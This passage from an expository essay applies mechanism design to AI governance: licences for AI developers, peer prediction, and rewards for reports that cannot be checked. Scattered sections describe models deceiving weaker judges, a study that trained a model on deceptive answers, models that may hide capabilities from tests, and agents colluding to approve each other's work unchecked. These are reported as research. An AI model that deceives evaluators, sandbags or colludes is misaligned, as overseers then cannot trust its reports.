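where the limit is the warmest or coolest temperature the resident would accept, σ is the standard deviation of the price over the past day, and *k* depends on the comfort setting. Suppose the average price is $75 per megawatt-hour, σ is $25 and *k* is 2. If a resident wants 72°F in summer and accepts up to 76°F, the thermostat bids $100 when the room reaches 74°F. The generators offered power at a price based on their actual costs. A central program then found the price at which supply met demand, and devices that had bid less waited.

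The market kept the line within its limit in all but one of more than 100,000 five-minute periods. Its effect on peak demand is less clear. Hammerstrom and colleagues calculated in one analysis that the highest loads fell by about 5% with a 750-kilowatt limit and by up to 20% with a 500-kilowatt limit. Their second analysis, which also counts power from local generators, gives average reductions of 19% and 30% in the peak flow through the line. Both analyses rely on an estimate of what the devices would have used at the average price. The same kind of estimate also showed an unexplained 5% increase in the peak during the months when the limit was too high to matter.

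Compared with the control group, homes on the real-time price saved 27%, those on the time-of-use price 30%, and those on the fixed price 2%. These savings came from accounts that the project funded, while residents kept paying their normal electricity bills. The real-time homes used as much electricity as the control homes, about 47 kilowatt-hours a day, so they saved by paying less per unit, partly by heating in the early morning, when power was cheap. But the real-time price also stayed below the fixed price in winter, when Hammerstrom and colleagues think it should have been higher. The groups are also hard to compare because about half of all participants got the contract they had asked for.

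The trial is good evidence that automatic bidding can coordinate many small devices, but much weaker evidence about honesty. The project's own software calculated the bids, so a resident could misreport only by choosing a misleading comfort setting, and no generator owner had a chance to inflate its costs. In the final survey, 55% of respondents could not remember which contract they had. A larger project that began in 2010 extended the approach to 11 utilities in five states, according to BPA, the federal power agency that helped run both projects.

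Lynne Kiesling, an economist who helped to design the trial's market, argues in a 2026 post on her blog, Knowledge Problem, that AI governance needs the kind of continuous feedback the market provides. When devices draw too much power, the price rises and they cut back within minutes, whereas developers typically evaluate an AI model once and then release it. Continuous feedback would help most where mistakes are reversible. A power line can often carry slightly too much power for five minutes, but a higher price cannot undo the harm from a dangerous model already in use.

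### Licences for AI developers

AI developers are producers too, and they know more than any regulator about how safe their models are and what it would cost to make them safer. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask when a regulator can get unsafe developers to choose to stay out of the market without driving out safe ones.

In one model, the regulator sees the results of a limited number of tests but cannot inspect a system's internal workings or training data. A developer's type is the probability of each possible result, and a rule divides these types into compliant and non-compliant. The regulator offers a menu of licences, each of which sets how much a developer may earn given its test results, up to a cap. A developer can pay an entry fee and choose a licence, or stay out. The menu works if every compliant developer can expect to earn more than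 the fee from at least one licence and no non-compliant developer can expect to do so from any.

The simplest licence pays the full cap if the system passes a test and nothing if it fails. With a fee of $15 million and a cap of $250 million, a non-compliant system must have at most a 6% chance of passing, because 6% of $250 million is $15 million. A higher cap requires a stricter test. With the same fee and a cap of $1.5 billion, the chance would have to be at most 1%.

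Singh and colleagues prove that a working menu exists if and only if the non-compliant types form a credal set, a closed and convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that any random mixture of non-compliant systems is also non-compliant, and closed means that the set includes its boundary.

Suppose a rule requires a triage system to be more than 85% accurate for both children and adults. One system scores 100% for children and 80% for adults, and another scores the reverse, so both break the rule. A developer that sends each patient to one of the two at random gets 90% for both groups and complies. But the mixture's expected earnings from any licence are the average of the two systems' expected earnings. If neither system's expected earnings cover the fee, the mixture's don't either, so the regulator must exclude the compliant mixture or admit at least one of the non-compliant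 systems. The regulator can avoid this problem if the non-compliant set is closed and convex, because a straight boundary can then separate any compliant type from the whole set, and the regulator can turn that boundary into a licence.

Singh and colleagues describe such mixing as a way around regulation. That is debatable in this example, since both groups of patients would get 90% accuracy. Either way, the rule cannot be enforced with licences.

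A regulator can enforce a minimum for a single average, such as overall accuracy, but it usually cannot enforce a checklist perfectly, even if it could enforce each item separately. It can also ban all mixtures of non-compliant systems, which keeps out every non-compliant developer but also some compliant ones. Alternatively, it can replace separate minimums for each group with one minimum for a weighted average of the groups, although a system could then make up for poor results in one group with good results in another.

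For rules about averages, the paper proposes a licence that works like a series of bets. Suppose the rule requires more than 90% accuracy. The licence is initially worth the entry fee, and the developer chooses how much to stake on each test case. At one possible stake, its value rises by 5% after each correct answer and falls by 45% after each error. A 90% accurate system breaks even on average, a 95% accurate system gains 2.5% per case, and an 88% accurate one loses 1%. The burden of proof is on the developer, and the regulator does not need to know in advance how good the system is.

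Singh and colleagues ran three experiments:

- **Mixtures.** A simulated developer mixed three prohibited types. A regulator that tested only against each type separately granted it a valuable licence, but one that tested against all their mixtures did not.
- **Misleading backgrounds.** Two image classifiers had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, after training on photographs in which 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water. The regulator wanted to keep out systems that relied on the background. The licence of a classifier trained to do well on every group reached the cap of 250, while an ordinary classifier never recovered its fee of 15. The difference came mainly from hard cases, such as waterbirds on land.
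- **Fairness.** Simulated developers bet that their systems treated two groups similarly enough. The licence gave non-compliant developers no reason to enter, but it used a measure that overstates the difference between groups, so some developers close to the limit could also stay out.

These experiments illustrate the theorem, but no real developer took part. The model assumes that developers know their own type and care only about their expected income from the licence. A company that wanted market share or publicity might enter at a loss. The model also takes each system's safety as given and charges everyone the same fee, so it leaves out a developer's cost of making an unsafe system safe. A regulator that wanted to pay for such improvements would face Baron and Myerson's problem again. The tests also have to reflect how a system behaves in use, which they may not if the system can hide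 its capabilities.

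## Rewarding reports that cannot be checked

The designer of the triage system needs some judgements that no later event will confirm, such as whether a software update made the system's advice better or worse. The nurses who use the system could judge this, but they may not look carefully, or may prefer to report something other than what they think. The methods for rewarding such reports build on a simpler case, in which the truth comes out later, as when a hospital's costs appear in its accounts or a test shows whether a patient had sepsis.

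### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a doctor at C believes that a patient has a 70% chance of sepsis, and tomorrow's test will settle the matter. If the system pays her in proportion to the probability she gave to whatever turns out to be true, she does best to say 100%. The quadratic scoring rule, a version of the squared error that Hao and Duan use to weight labelers, removes this temptation by charging for confidence:

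score = 2 × (probability stated for what happened) − (sum of the squares of all the stated probabilities).

She now expects 0.58 if she says 70%, but only 0.40 if she says 100%. In general, if she believes the probabilities *p* and states the probabilities *q*, her expected score is

2Σ*pq* − Σ*q*² = Σ*p*² − Σ(*p* − *q*)².

Her report cannot change Σ*p*², so a lie lowers her expected score by the squared distance between what she reports and what she believes. Honest reporting still gives her the highest expected score if the designer multiplies all the scores by a positive number or adds a constant to them.

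### Peer prediction

When a report can never be checked against the truth, the designer can score it against another person's report. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, a working paper version of an article published in 2005, showed how to do this for product reviews and grant panels. To apply their numbers to the software update, suppose it is equally likely to be good or poor. A good update works well for 85% of the nurses who try it, and a poor one for 45%.

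Paying nurses for agreeing with each other would not get them to report honestly. A nurse for whom the update worked badly still thinks there is a 54% chance that it worked well for a colleague, so if she wants to match the colleague, she will say "good".

Peer prediction treats her report as a forecast of what the colleague will say:

1. The nurse reports only what she saw.
2. The designer calculates what someone who saw that would expect of a colleague. After "good", the chance that the colleague also says "good" is 71%. After "poor", it is 54%.
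3. The colleague reports without knowing what the nurse said.
4. The designer scores the forecast with the quadratic rule.

| | Colleague says "good" | Colleague says "poor" |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse says "good" | 0.83 | −0.01 |
| Nurse says "poor" | 0.57 | 0.43 |

If the colleague is honest, a nurse who saw a poor result expects a score of 0.50 for reporting "poor" and 0.44 for reporting "good". A nurse who saw a good result expects 0.59 for reporting "good" and 0.53 for reporting "poor". When a nurse reports honestly, the designer enters the forecast she would have made herself, and the scoring rule gives that forecast the highest expected score. She doesn't have to calculate anything, but she has to trust the designer to calculate the forecast correctly.

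The nurse also needs a reason to try the update. If she reports "good" without trying it, her expected score is 0.537, only 0.022 less than she would get on average by trying it and reporting honestly. If she values the effort of trying it at $5, the designer would have to pay about $230 per point to make it worthwhile, and the best and worst payments would differ by nearly $200. Miller and colleagues suggest scoring each nurse against several others and averaging the results, which reduces the effect of luck. With at least three nurses, the designer can also balance the budget by making each nurse pay for a score that her own report cannot affect.

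### The Bayesian truth serum

The designer needs to know the figures of 85% and 45% to calculate the forecasts. In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed a method, the Bayesian truth serum, that gets the missing information from the respondents. Each nurse gives her own answer and also predicts what share of the nurses will give each answer. The designer then does the following:

1. Count the share of nurses who gave each answer.
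2. Take the geometric mean of the predictions for each answer.
3. Pay each nurse the logarithm of the actual share divided by the mean prediction for the answer she gave.
4. Add a score for the accuracy of her own predictions.

An answer therefore earns a high reward if it is more common than the nurses predicted. Suppose the update is poor and many nurses all answer honestly. About 55% say "poor", while the mean prediction for that answer is 37%. "Poor" then earns log(55/37), or about 0.38. "Good" earns −0.30, because 45% give that answer and the mean prediction is 61%.

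The method works because people's experience affects what they expect others to say. Nurses who saw a poor result predict that 46% will say "poor", while nurses who saw a good result predict 29%. A nurse who saw a poor result therefore thinks that her colleagues, on average, underestimate how many will say "poor". She expects 0.15 from step 3 if she is honest and −0.19 if she lies. The designer no longer needs to know the probabilities, but the proof still assumes that all the nurses started with the same ones.

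### Outweighing a private aim

So far the nurses have cared only about their pay, but an AI agent may also care about what its report leads to. Bergemann and colleagues give an example with two agents, each of which privately values acting at 1. The human wants both to act when conditions are good and neither to act when they are bad. Conditions are good half the time, and both agents are then type H. When conditions are bad, one agent, chosen at random, is type L and the other is type H.

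A type-L agent therefore knows that its peer is type H. A type-H agent believes there is a 2/3 probability that its peer is type H. The quadratic rule turns these beliefs into scores.

| | Peer reports H | Peer reports L |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reports H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Agent reports L | 1 | −1 |

If its peer is honest, an H agent earns 5/9 on average for telling the truth and 1/3 for lying. An L agent earns 1 for telling the truth and 7/9 for lying. Lying therefore reduces either agent's average earnings by 2/9.

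The L agent has a reason to lie. If it claims to be H, both agents will be told to act, which is worth 1 to it, far more than the 2/9 it loses in score by lying. But the designer can multiply every score by a number Λ. The lie then lowers the agent's score by 2Λ/9, which is more than 1 if Λ is above 4.5. In the mechanism that Bergemann and colleagues propose, the designer also subtracts whatever an agent of the reported type would gain from the action, and sets an infinite penalty for disobeying. Any positive Λ is then enough to deter the lie in this example.

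The same reasoning works for any finite number of types. Let δ be the smallest squared distance between the beliefs of two types, and let *M* be the most that an agent could gain from any lie. A lie reduces the agent's expected reward by at least Λδ, so honesty is best if Λ is at least *M*/δ. The argument does not depend on what the designer wants the agents to do, so the designer can implement any rule that requires only actions the agents can take.

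Cremer and McLean (1988) had found a similar result for auctions in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*. When bidders know things about each other that the seller does not, a well-designed auction can earn the seller as much on average as if the seller knew what every bidder was willing to pay, leaving the bidders no information rent.

Suppose a bed costs either $100 or $300 at hospital B, the same is true at hospital C, and the two costs match 80% of the time. The network wants to pay B exactly its cost, but a low-cost B could then claim $300 and gain $200. So the network attaches a bet to that claim. B gets an extra $70 if C also reports $300, and loses $280 if C reports $100. An honest high-cost B breaks even on the bet on average. A low-cost B that lied would expect to lose $210 on it, which is more than the $200 it would gain from lying.

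### When the assumptions fail

These results are so strong that economists generally read them as a warning about the assumptions behind them. One assumption is that rewards and penalties can be as large as necessary. Even in the hospital example, an honest high-cost B has a 20% chance of receiving only $20 for a bed that cost it $300. If the two costs matched only 51% of the time, B would have to risk a loss of about $5,100 to prove a difference of $200. *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions* (Amarante, 2003) notes that an earlier paper by Robert showed that full extraction fails if bidders dislike risk or have a limit on what they can lose.

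AI agents may not avoid this problem. Bergemann and colleagues point out that a developer can increase an agent's reward without spending money, and that the reward has no upper limit. But a larger reward deters lying only if the agent cares proportionally more about it. Many training methods also rescale rewards to a standard range, which undoes some or all of the increase.

Different types must also have different beliefs about their peers. Suppose B's bed costs $300 because of old equipment, which is unrelated to C's costs. B then has the same beliefs about C as a low-cost B would, so the bet is equally attractive to both and cannot separate them. *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* (Heifetz and Neeman, 2006) shows that Cremer and McLean's result depends on people's beliefs revealing their preferences. This may be a serious problem for AI systems.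 Two versions of a model trained on nearly the same data could have different aims and still expect the same behaviour from other models. No value of Λ would separate them, because δ would be zero.

The designer must also know those beliefs. In the update example, a nurse expects a larger reward for saying "good" only if she thinks the chance of a colleague saying "good" is above 62%, halfway between the two forecasts. If the update worked well for her, but she has heard complaints from other wards and puts that chance at 55%, she will say "poor". Miller and colleagues would let her report such background information separately, preferably before she tries the update. Witkowski and Parkes, in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, call the need for shared starting beliefs a significant obstacle to using the method.

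### Agreeing on an empty answer

Honesty is only one of the equilibria in peer prediction. If every nurse says "good" without trying the update, they do less work and each earns 0.83, compared with an average of 0.56 when all are honest. A nurse who said "poor" while the others said "good" would earn 0.57, so no nurse has a reason to switch.

People reach such equilibria in practice. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) ran the first controlled online experiment on a peer prediction mechanism, in which participants played a repeated game together in real time. The participants learned to coordinate on uninformative answers. Without peer prediction, most were consistently truthful, so the payments may have made the reports worse. Some other experiments have found honest reporting under such payments, so the evidence is mixed. AI agents can also stop giving informative reports.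 *PROVE* (2026) describes agents that, over a long interaction, came to approve each other's work without checking it.

Later mechanisms use several similar tasks so that empty agreement earns nothing. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) describes a rule for two people that rewards agreement on the same task and subtracts their agreement on different tasks. Suppose the nurses assess many independent updates of the kind described above. Two honest nurses agree about the same update 62.5% of the time. Their reports on two different updates match by chance 54.5% of the time, so they earn 0.08 on average. If both always say "good", they agree 100% of the time in both comparisons and earn nothing.

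That rule is designed for two possible answers. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) extends it to more than two with the Correlated Agreement mechanism, which rewards pairs of answers that tend to occur together. Participants earn no more in any other equilibrium than in the honest one, and they always earn less if they answer without looking at the task. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) introduces a mechanism in which honesty is each participant's best strategy whatever the others do. It needs only a fixed number of tasks, while earlier mechanisms with this property needed an unlimited number.

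Two nurses could still agree to swap "good" and "poor" in their reports and earn the same 0.08. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves that a large class of mechanisms cannot reward honest reports strictly more than such relabelled ones if the designer does not know the starting probabilities. This failure is fairly harmless because the nurses have no reason to prefer the swapped code, and the designer could detect it with a single update of known quality.

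More worryingly, the nurses could coordinate on something easier to observe than quality. Suppose half the updates arrive in the morning, and the nurses call those "good" and the rest "poor". They would always agree on the same update and would match half the time on different ones, for an average reward of 0.50, six times the average for honest reports. The theorems exclude this case by assuming that the nurses have no information except what they saw of the update. A designer could deter this coordination by sending a random sample of updates to a trusted expert, which would make some of the reports checkable. Miller and colleagues suggest something similar when rating patterns look suspicious.

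### Peer prediction for language models

Developers get reports they cannot check when a model answers questions that its evaluators could not answer themselves. They often have another language model grade the answers, but a capable model may be able to fool a weaker judge. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction instead.

Several models, the participants, answer the same question. A separate and possibly much weaker model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant was to give the answer it gave. The expert makes this estimate once without help and once after reading another participant's answer. The participant whose answer the expert read receives

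log(probability with its answer) − log(probability without it).

If a participant's answer raises the probability from 10% to 40%, the participant earns log 4, or about 1.39. Every participant takes each role in turn. The expert never has to decide which answer is right. It replaces the designer in Bergemann and colleagues' theory, who knows everyone's beliefs.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium if everyone starts from the same beliefs, and that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. When starting beliefs differ, honest reporting is still approximately best if there are many participants and experts and both groups come from the same population.

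In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then tried to restore the accuracy without using any correct answers. Four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from a set of about 37,000. The researchers then trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the grades of a judge with 7 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as the expert's 135 million.

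The results depended on the gap in size between the models. When deceptive models were 5 to 20 times as large as the judge, its grades identified honest answers less reliably than random guessing. Peer prediction did well even when the participants were over 100 times as large as the expert. Qiu and colleagues explain that a capable expert can work out much of the answer itself, so another participant's answer changes its prediction only a little. A weak expert relies more on what it reads, so an honest answer improves its prediction more and a misleading one worsens it more.

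The detailed results don't fit this explanation neatly. In one test, each model answered both honestly and deceptively, and Qiu and colleagues counted how often the honest answers scored higher.

| Expert | Participant | Honest version scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM, 0.36 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 80% |
| SmolLM, 0.36 billion | SmolLM, 0.36 billion | 54% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 44% |
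| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 81% |

A much smaller expert did well, as did a larger one, but one with less than half the participant's parameters did worse than chance. So the choice of expert matters, and size alone does not predict which experts will do well. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several experts on questions with known answers.

A strong expert can even make the scores misleading. In a test on models with up to 8 billion parameters, scores from a 7-billion-parameter expert correlated negatively with correctness (−0.16), while grades from a judge of the same size correlated positively (0.24). A developer with a sufficiently capable and trustworthy model should probably use it as a judge. The correlation between average score and average accuracy across subfields also varied by subject, from 0.82 in biology and 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities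 and −0.56 in general knowledge.

Most of the deceptive models were following instructions to lie. Qiu and colleagues also tested a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary RLHF, and found a similar pattern. But none of these models was trying to defeat peer prediction, and the theorems cover only a participant that deceives alone. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least half of the participants were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, but results were mixed with three.

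Models can also agree on a falsehood without colluding, because many learn the same mistakes from the same web pages. If most participants believe a mistaken claim about the humanities or general knowledge, an answer that repeats it helps the expert predict the other answers, and a correct answer may earn less.

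## When people hold both preferences and relevant facts

Hospital C may have a stake in the triage system's settings and also hold records showing how well each setting works for everyone. Economists call values interdependent when what one actor knows changes how much an outcome is worth to another. The VCG mechanism, which charges each participant for the loss it causes the others, assumes this doesn't happen.

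### How a lie about the facts lowers the charge

Suppose the hospitals must again choose between a cautious and a fast setting, and the fast one may have a fault that makes it miss sepsis in elderly patients. The cautious setting is worth $40,000 a year to each of A and B if the fault exists, and $10,000 to each if it doesn't. C has a team that would catch the missed cases, so the fast setting is worth $50,000 to C either way. Only C's records show whether the fault exists, and they show that it does.

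If C reports the fault, the cautious setting wins by 80 to 50 (in thousands of dollars), and C pays nothing and gains nothing. If C denies the fault, the cautious setting seems to be worth only 20 to A and B, so the fast setting wins. The designer charges C 20 for the loss it seems to have caused them. C gains 30, while A and B actually lose 80.

VCG normally works because a hospital cannot change the price it pays for getting the outcome it wants. Here, C's report about the fault changes how much A and B seem to lose, which changes what C pays.

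### Why one payment cannot prevent both lies

The designer could prevent either lie if it were the only one possible. If everyone knew that the fast setting was worth 50 to C, a price of 50 would leave C with no reason to lie about the fault. If everyone knew about the fault, ordinary VCG would make C honest about its preference.

Now suppose that C's value for the fast setting could be anything from 0 to 100, and that only C knows this value and whether the fault exists. For C to get the fast setting only when it should, the price must equal what the others lose, which is 80 if there is a fault and 20 if there isn't. But C would then always deny the fault and pay 20. To prevent this, the designer must charge the same price whatever C says about the fault, and any single price leads to some wrong decisions. At a price of 50, C gets the fast setting if it values it at 60, even when the others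 lose 80, and goes without if it values it at 40, even when the others would lose only 20.

Eric Maskin published an early version of this result in 1992. *Efficient Auctions* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2000) illustrates it with two companies bidding to drill for oil. Each privately knows its own drilling cost and how much oil lies under one half of the land. Suppose one company has found $5 million worth of oil and would spend $2 million on drilling. If it had found $7 million worth and faced costs of $4 million, it would expect the same profit and bid the same way. But if its rival's cost is $3 million, the company should win in the first case and lose in the second. No auction can produce both outcomes if the company's bids are the same in each case.

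*Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2001) proves the general theorem. When private information has more than one dimension and is independent across actors, a mechanism can be both efficient and incentive compatible only in special cases, such as private values and certain symmetrical situations. Outside subsidies would not help, because the proof does not require a balanced budget.

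The theorem compares how an actor weighs its pieces of information with how the whole group would weigh them. Suppose C has one piece of news about each setting. A point of good news about either setting is worth 1 to C, but to the three hospitals together it is worth 3 for the cautious setting and 2 for the fast one. C's behaviour can depend only on the difference between its two pieces of news, while the efficient decision gives them weights of 3 and 2. Such ratios would match only by coincidence. Jehiel and Moldovanu's 1998 working paper also gives an example in which efficiency fails even if one actor's information has only a tiny effect on another's value. The theorem rules out only perfect efficiency, so the loss in such a case could be small.

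In Dasgupta and Maskin's auction, each bidder states what it would bid at each value the item might have to its rival. The auction is efficient if a single number sums up each bidder's information and that information affects the bidder's own value more than the rival's. If the actors' information is correlated, bets like those of Cremer and McLean may also work, provided the payments can be large enough.

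A designer can also settle for a result that is only partly efficient. *Constant Approximation for Private Interdependent Valuations* (Eden, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) proves that a truthful auction for one item can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best possible welfare. The result requires diminishing returns, meaning that one bidder's favorable information adds less to a value when the others' information is already favorable. *Private Interdependent Valuations* (2024) cites earlier work that guarantees 1/5.55, or about 18%, of the best possible welfare for such an auction. This is a worst-case figure, but a guarantee this low would do little to reassure a hospital.

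### Deciding first and settling later

The impossibility result applies when payments depend only on what people report. *Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues, 2024) lets the designer wait for more evidence before settling the payments. The designer still makes the decision from the reports, then obtains an estimate of the state, meaning the facts that affect everyone, and uses it to calculate how much each actor's participation reduced the others' payoffs.

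In the hospital example, the designer could run the fast setting for a year and count the sepsis cases it missed at A and B. If C had lied, the count would reveal the fault, and C would owe 80 instead of 20.

| What C reports when the fault exists | Setting | C's charge and net gain, ordinary VCG | C's charge and net gain, data-driven VCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a fault | Cautious | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
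| There is no fault | Fast | 20 and 30 | 80 and −30 |

In general, let *x*\* be the decision, ω̂ the estimate of the state, and θⱼ the preferences that actor *j* reports. Actor *i* receives

*h*ᵢ + Σ *u*ⱼ(*x*\*, ω̂, θⱼ),

where the sum covers everyone except *i*, and *u*ⱼ is the value of the decision to actor *j*. The term *h*ᵢ can be anything that *i*'s own report does not affect. In the table, it is minus the value that A and B would have got from the decision made without C.

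If the estimate is exact, C's payoff is its own value, plus the true value of the decision to A and B, plus a term it cannot change. C therefore wants the decision with the highest true total value. If A and B are honest, C helps the designer find that decision by being honest too. Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues call the result a posterior equilibrium, meaning that no hospital would regret having been honest, even after learning the others' reports, provided the others were honest. This property is weaker than strategyproofness, because C might want to lie to offset a false report from A about the facts.

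The rule can also pay people for useful information. Suppose only A and C share a system, and caution runs from 0 to 100. A wants the level that the medical evidence supports, and C wants 10 points more. A's own evidence supports 30, but C's records raise the best estimate to 50. A therefore wants 50 and C wants 60, so the designer sets caution at 55, halfway between them. Without C, A would have chosen 30, which is 20 points too low. If A's harm equals the square of the distance between the setting and the level A wants, C's participation reduces A's expected harm from 400 to 25, so C receives 375. If C wanted 50 points more than the evidence supports, the setting would be 75, A's expected harm would rise from 400 to 625, and C would pay 225.

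These payments may require an outside subsidy. For example, when everyone wants the same thing and differs only in what they know, nobody owes a payment for biasing the decision, but everyone whose information changes the estimate can expect to receive one.

How well the rule works depends on the quality of the later data. Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues prove three results:

- **The data reveal the state.** Honest reporting is a posterior equilibrium, whatever the form of people's preferences.
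- **The estimate is noisy but right on average.** The same holds if everyone's value is linear in the state. If an audit puts a loss of 80 at either 60 or 100, with even odds, C still expects to pay 80.
- **The estimate improves with more data.** Honesty is approximately optimal, and the most anyone can gain by lying approaches zero. This requires that small changes in the facts never cause sudden jumps in people's values, and that small changes in private information never cause jumps in beliefs.

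The second result can fail when losses are not linear. Suppose the loss to A and B is the square of the number of missed cases. If the true number is four, the loss is 16, but an audit that is equally likely to find two or six leads to an average charge of 20. If the fast setting is worth 18 to C, C should get it, but would rather lie to avoid the charge.

In the third result, the gain from lying is at most twice the largest average error that the estimate causes in the others' total value. If that error is 5, nobody can gain more than 10. When the estimate is a simple average, quadrupling the amount of data typically halves the error and therefore the limit.

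### Clicks on advertisements

In an auction for one advertising space, a reasonable-looking use of later data can fail. Each advertiser privately knows what a click is worth to it and has information about how often people will click. A common way to use the data is to charge the winner the rival's value per click for each click it receives.

This works if every advertisement would attract the same number of clicks. The space should then go to whoever values a click most, and nobody can gain by misreporting the click rate.

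But suppose a click is worth $3 to a shoe shop and $2 to a bookshop, and that out of 100 viewers, one would click on the shoe shop's advertisement and four on the bookshop's. Reaching those viewers is worth $3 to the shoe shop and $8 to the bookshop, so the bookshop should win. The shoe shop can win anyway by claiming that every viewer will click. It pays only for the clicks it actually gets, so it pays $2 for one click and makes a profit of $1.

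The data-driven rule would charge the shoe shop the $8 that the bookshop lost. But nobody saw the bookshop's advertisement, so this auction produces no data on how many clicks it would have received. The platform needs an estimate from elsewhere, such as earlier auctions.

Alternatively, it can sometimes show the losing advertisement and charge the winner for the clicks the loser gets. If the loser appears 1% of the time, the winner must pay 100 times the loser's value for each of those clicks. The average charge is then right, but reducing these wrong placements makes each charge larger and riskier.

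### Replies from a language model

Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues apply the same rule to a language model whose replies several companies want to influence. Soumalias and colleagues had designed MOSAIC for companies that want the model to write different things. In the new theory, the companies may also have data that would make the reply more accurate. For instance, a travel agency may earn commission from one hotel and also know which hotels guests complain about.

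The platform combines the companies' reports and looks for the best balance between benefiting the companies and staying close to the reply its own model would give. With the usual penalty for moving away from that reply, the solution is a lottery of the same form as MOSAIC's. The platform then uses clicks, follow-up questions and reading time to estimate what the user wanted, and settles the payments. The travel agency pays for steering users towards its favourite hotel, but earns money if its data make the reply more useful to the other companies without shifting the reply much in the agency's favour.

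This application is a theoretical proposal, and its guarantees depend on the estimate of what the user wanted. Clicks show that a reply attracted attention, which a misleading reply may also do. If the platform treats attention as the true measure of what the user wanted, the payments will reward companies for predicting and attracting attention.

### Asking people how things turned out

Payments can also depend on what participants report after the decision. Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, proposed a mechanism with two rounds of reports. The designer uses the first round to make the decision. Participants then see how well it worked for them and report this in the second round. The designer pays each participant according to what the others report. If C lied about the fault, A and B would later report their losses, and C would have to pay for those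 losses.

Mezzetti proved that such a mechanism can be efficient, but it relies on A and B reporting honestly when they gain nothing by it. Their second reports affect only other people's payments, so A could exaggerate its loss to punish C at no cost to itself. *Dynamic Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Nath, Zoeter and colleagues, 2015) presents a mechanism for repeated decisions that makes honesty strictly better than lying. Some parties may also not want to take part. *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values* (Kunimoto and Zhang, 2020) gives an example of trade between a buyer and a seller in which the general version of Mezzetti's mechanism never guarantees that both will want to.

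The data-driven rule needs less information because A and B don't have to measure or report how much they lost. It combines an estimate of the facts, such as the number of missed cases, with the preferences they have already reported. If no independent data exist but the hospitals later observe the facts, the designer can ask them to report what they saw, as long as each hospital's payment uses only what the others say. A hospital then neither gains nor loses by lying in this second round.

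### When nobody has much exclusive information

C has so much room to lie because nobody else can tell whether the fault exists. McLean and Postlewaite (2015), in *Implementation with interdependent valuations*, measure this advantage by an actor's informational size, which is roughly how far its report is expected to move the estimate of the state when everyone else is honest. If A's and B's records already show whether the fault exists, C's informational size is zero, and VCG works without later data.

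More generally, if there are *n* actors and no outcome is worth more than *M* to any of them, an actor's gain from lying is at most

2*M*(*n* − 1) × (change in the estimated probabilities).

The last term adds up the sizes of the changes in the probabilities of all states. Suppose *M* is 100 for the three hospitals. If C's lie lowers the estimated probability of a fault from 51% to 50%, the probability of no fault rises by the same amount, for a total change of 0.02. C can then gain at most 8. If the lie lowers the probability from 90% to 10%, the limit is 640, which is too high to be useful.

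A small reward based on peer scoring can outweigh a small gain from lying, if an actor's private information changes what it expects the others to report. McLean and Postlewaite also show that as more people independently observe the same facts, each person's informational size shrinks so quickly that the total of these rewards approaches zero. A designer might therefore rely on this approach for a fault that thousands of nurses could notice, but not for one that appears only in C's records.

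### When later data cannot settle the payments

Some decisions prevent the designer from getting the data it needs. Suppose C prefers the cautious setting and falsely reports a fault to get it. The fast setting never runs, so nobody sees that it would have worked. The designer could test the fast setting on old records or in a short trial, but a trial may be unacceptable if the fault might be real.

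Even when the data arrive, they may come too late. The incentive to be honest depends only on the total charge, so the designer can charge C 20 when the fast setting starts and another 60 when the fault comes to light, but C must still be able to pay the 60 by then. A deposit would help, though C would have to put up enough to cover the worst outcome.

C may also be able to influence the data. If it runs the audit, it can hide missed cases just as it hid the fault. If A and B run the audit and receive the money that C pays, they have a reason to exaggerate. The designer cannot avoid this by calculating the state from everyone's original reports, even if those reports would be enough to reveal it, because C's lie would then change its own charge again.

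Better data also do not help if people care directly about one another's preferences. In an example from Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues, two people compete for an object, and the first values it less the more the second wants it. The second can claim not to want it at all, which makes the object seem more valuable to the first. Since the rule pays each person according to the other's apparent value, the second receives more by lying. Data about the object would not expose the lie, because the lie is about what the second person wants.

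## Obtaining data from those who hold it

So far, C has only told the designer about its records of missed sepsis cases. To repair the fault, the designer needs the records themselves so that it can train a better model. Obtaining data differs from asking for an opinion because the holder can copy data at no cost, hand over only part of them or make them up. Data also often reveal things about people who never agreed to share anything. Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018), in *A Marketplace for Data*, add that a dataset's value depends on which other datasets the buyer has, and that buyers can rarely tell whether data will be useful before trying them.

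### Why data sell too cheaply

Suppose a company wants the health records of two groups of patients with the same inherited condition. Each group values the secrecy of its information at 10. Because the groups are similar, either group's records reveal 80% of the other's information. The two sets of records together are worth 12 to the company.

A group that expects the other to sell will lose 8 whatever it does. Selling adds only 2 to that loss, so the group accepts a price of 2. If both groups reason this way, the company pays 4 for data worth 12 and gains 8. The groups receive 4 but lose secrecy worth 20, a net loss of 16, and neither could have done better by refusing alone.

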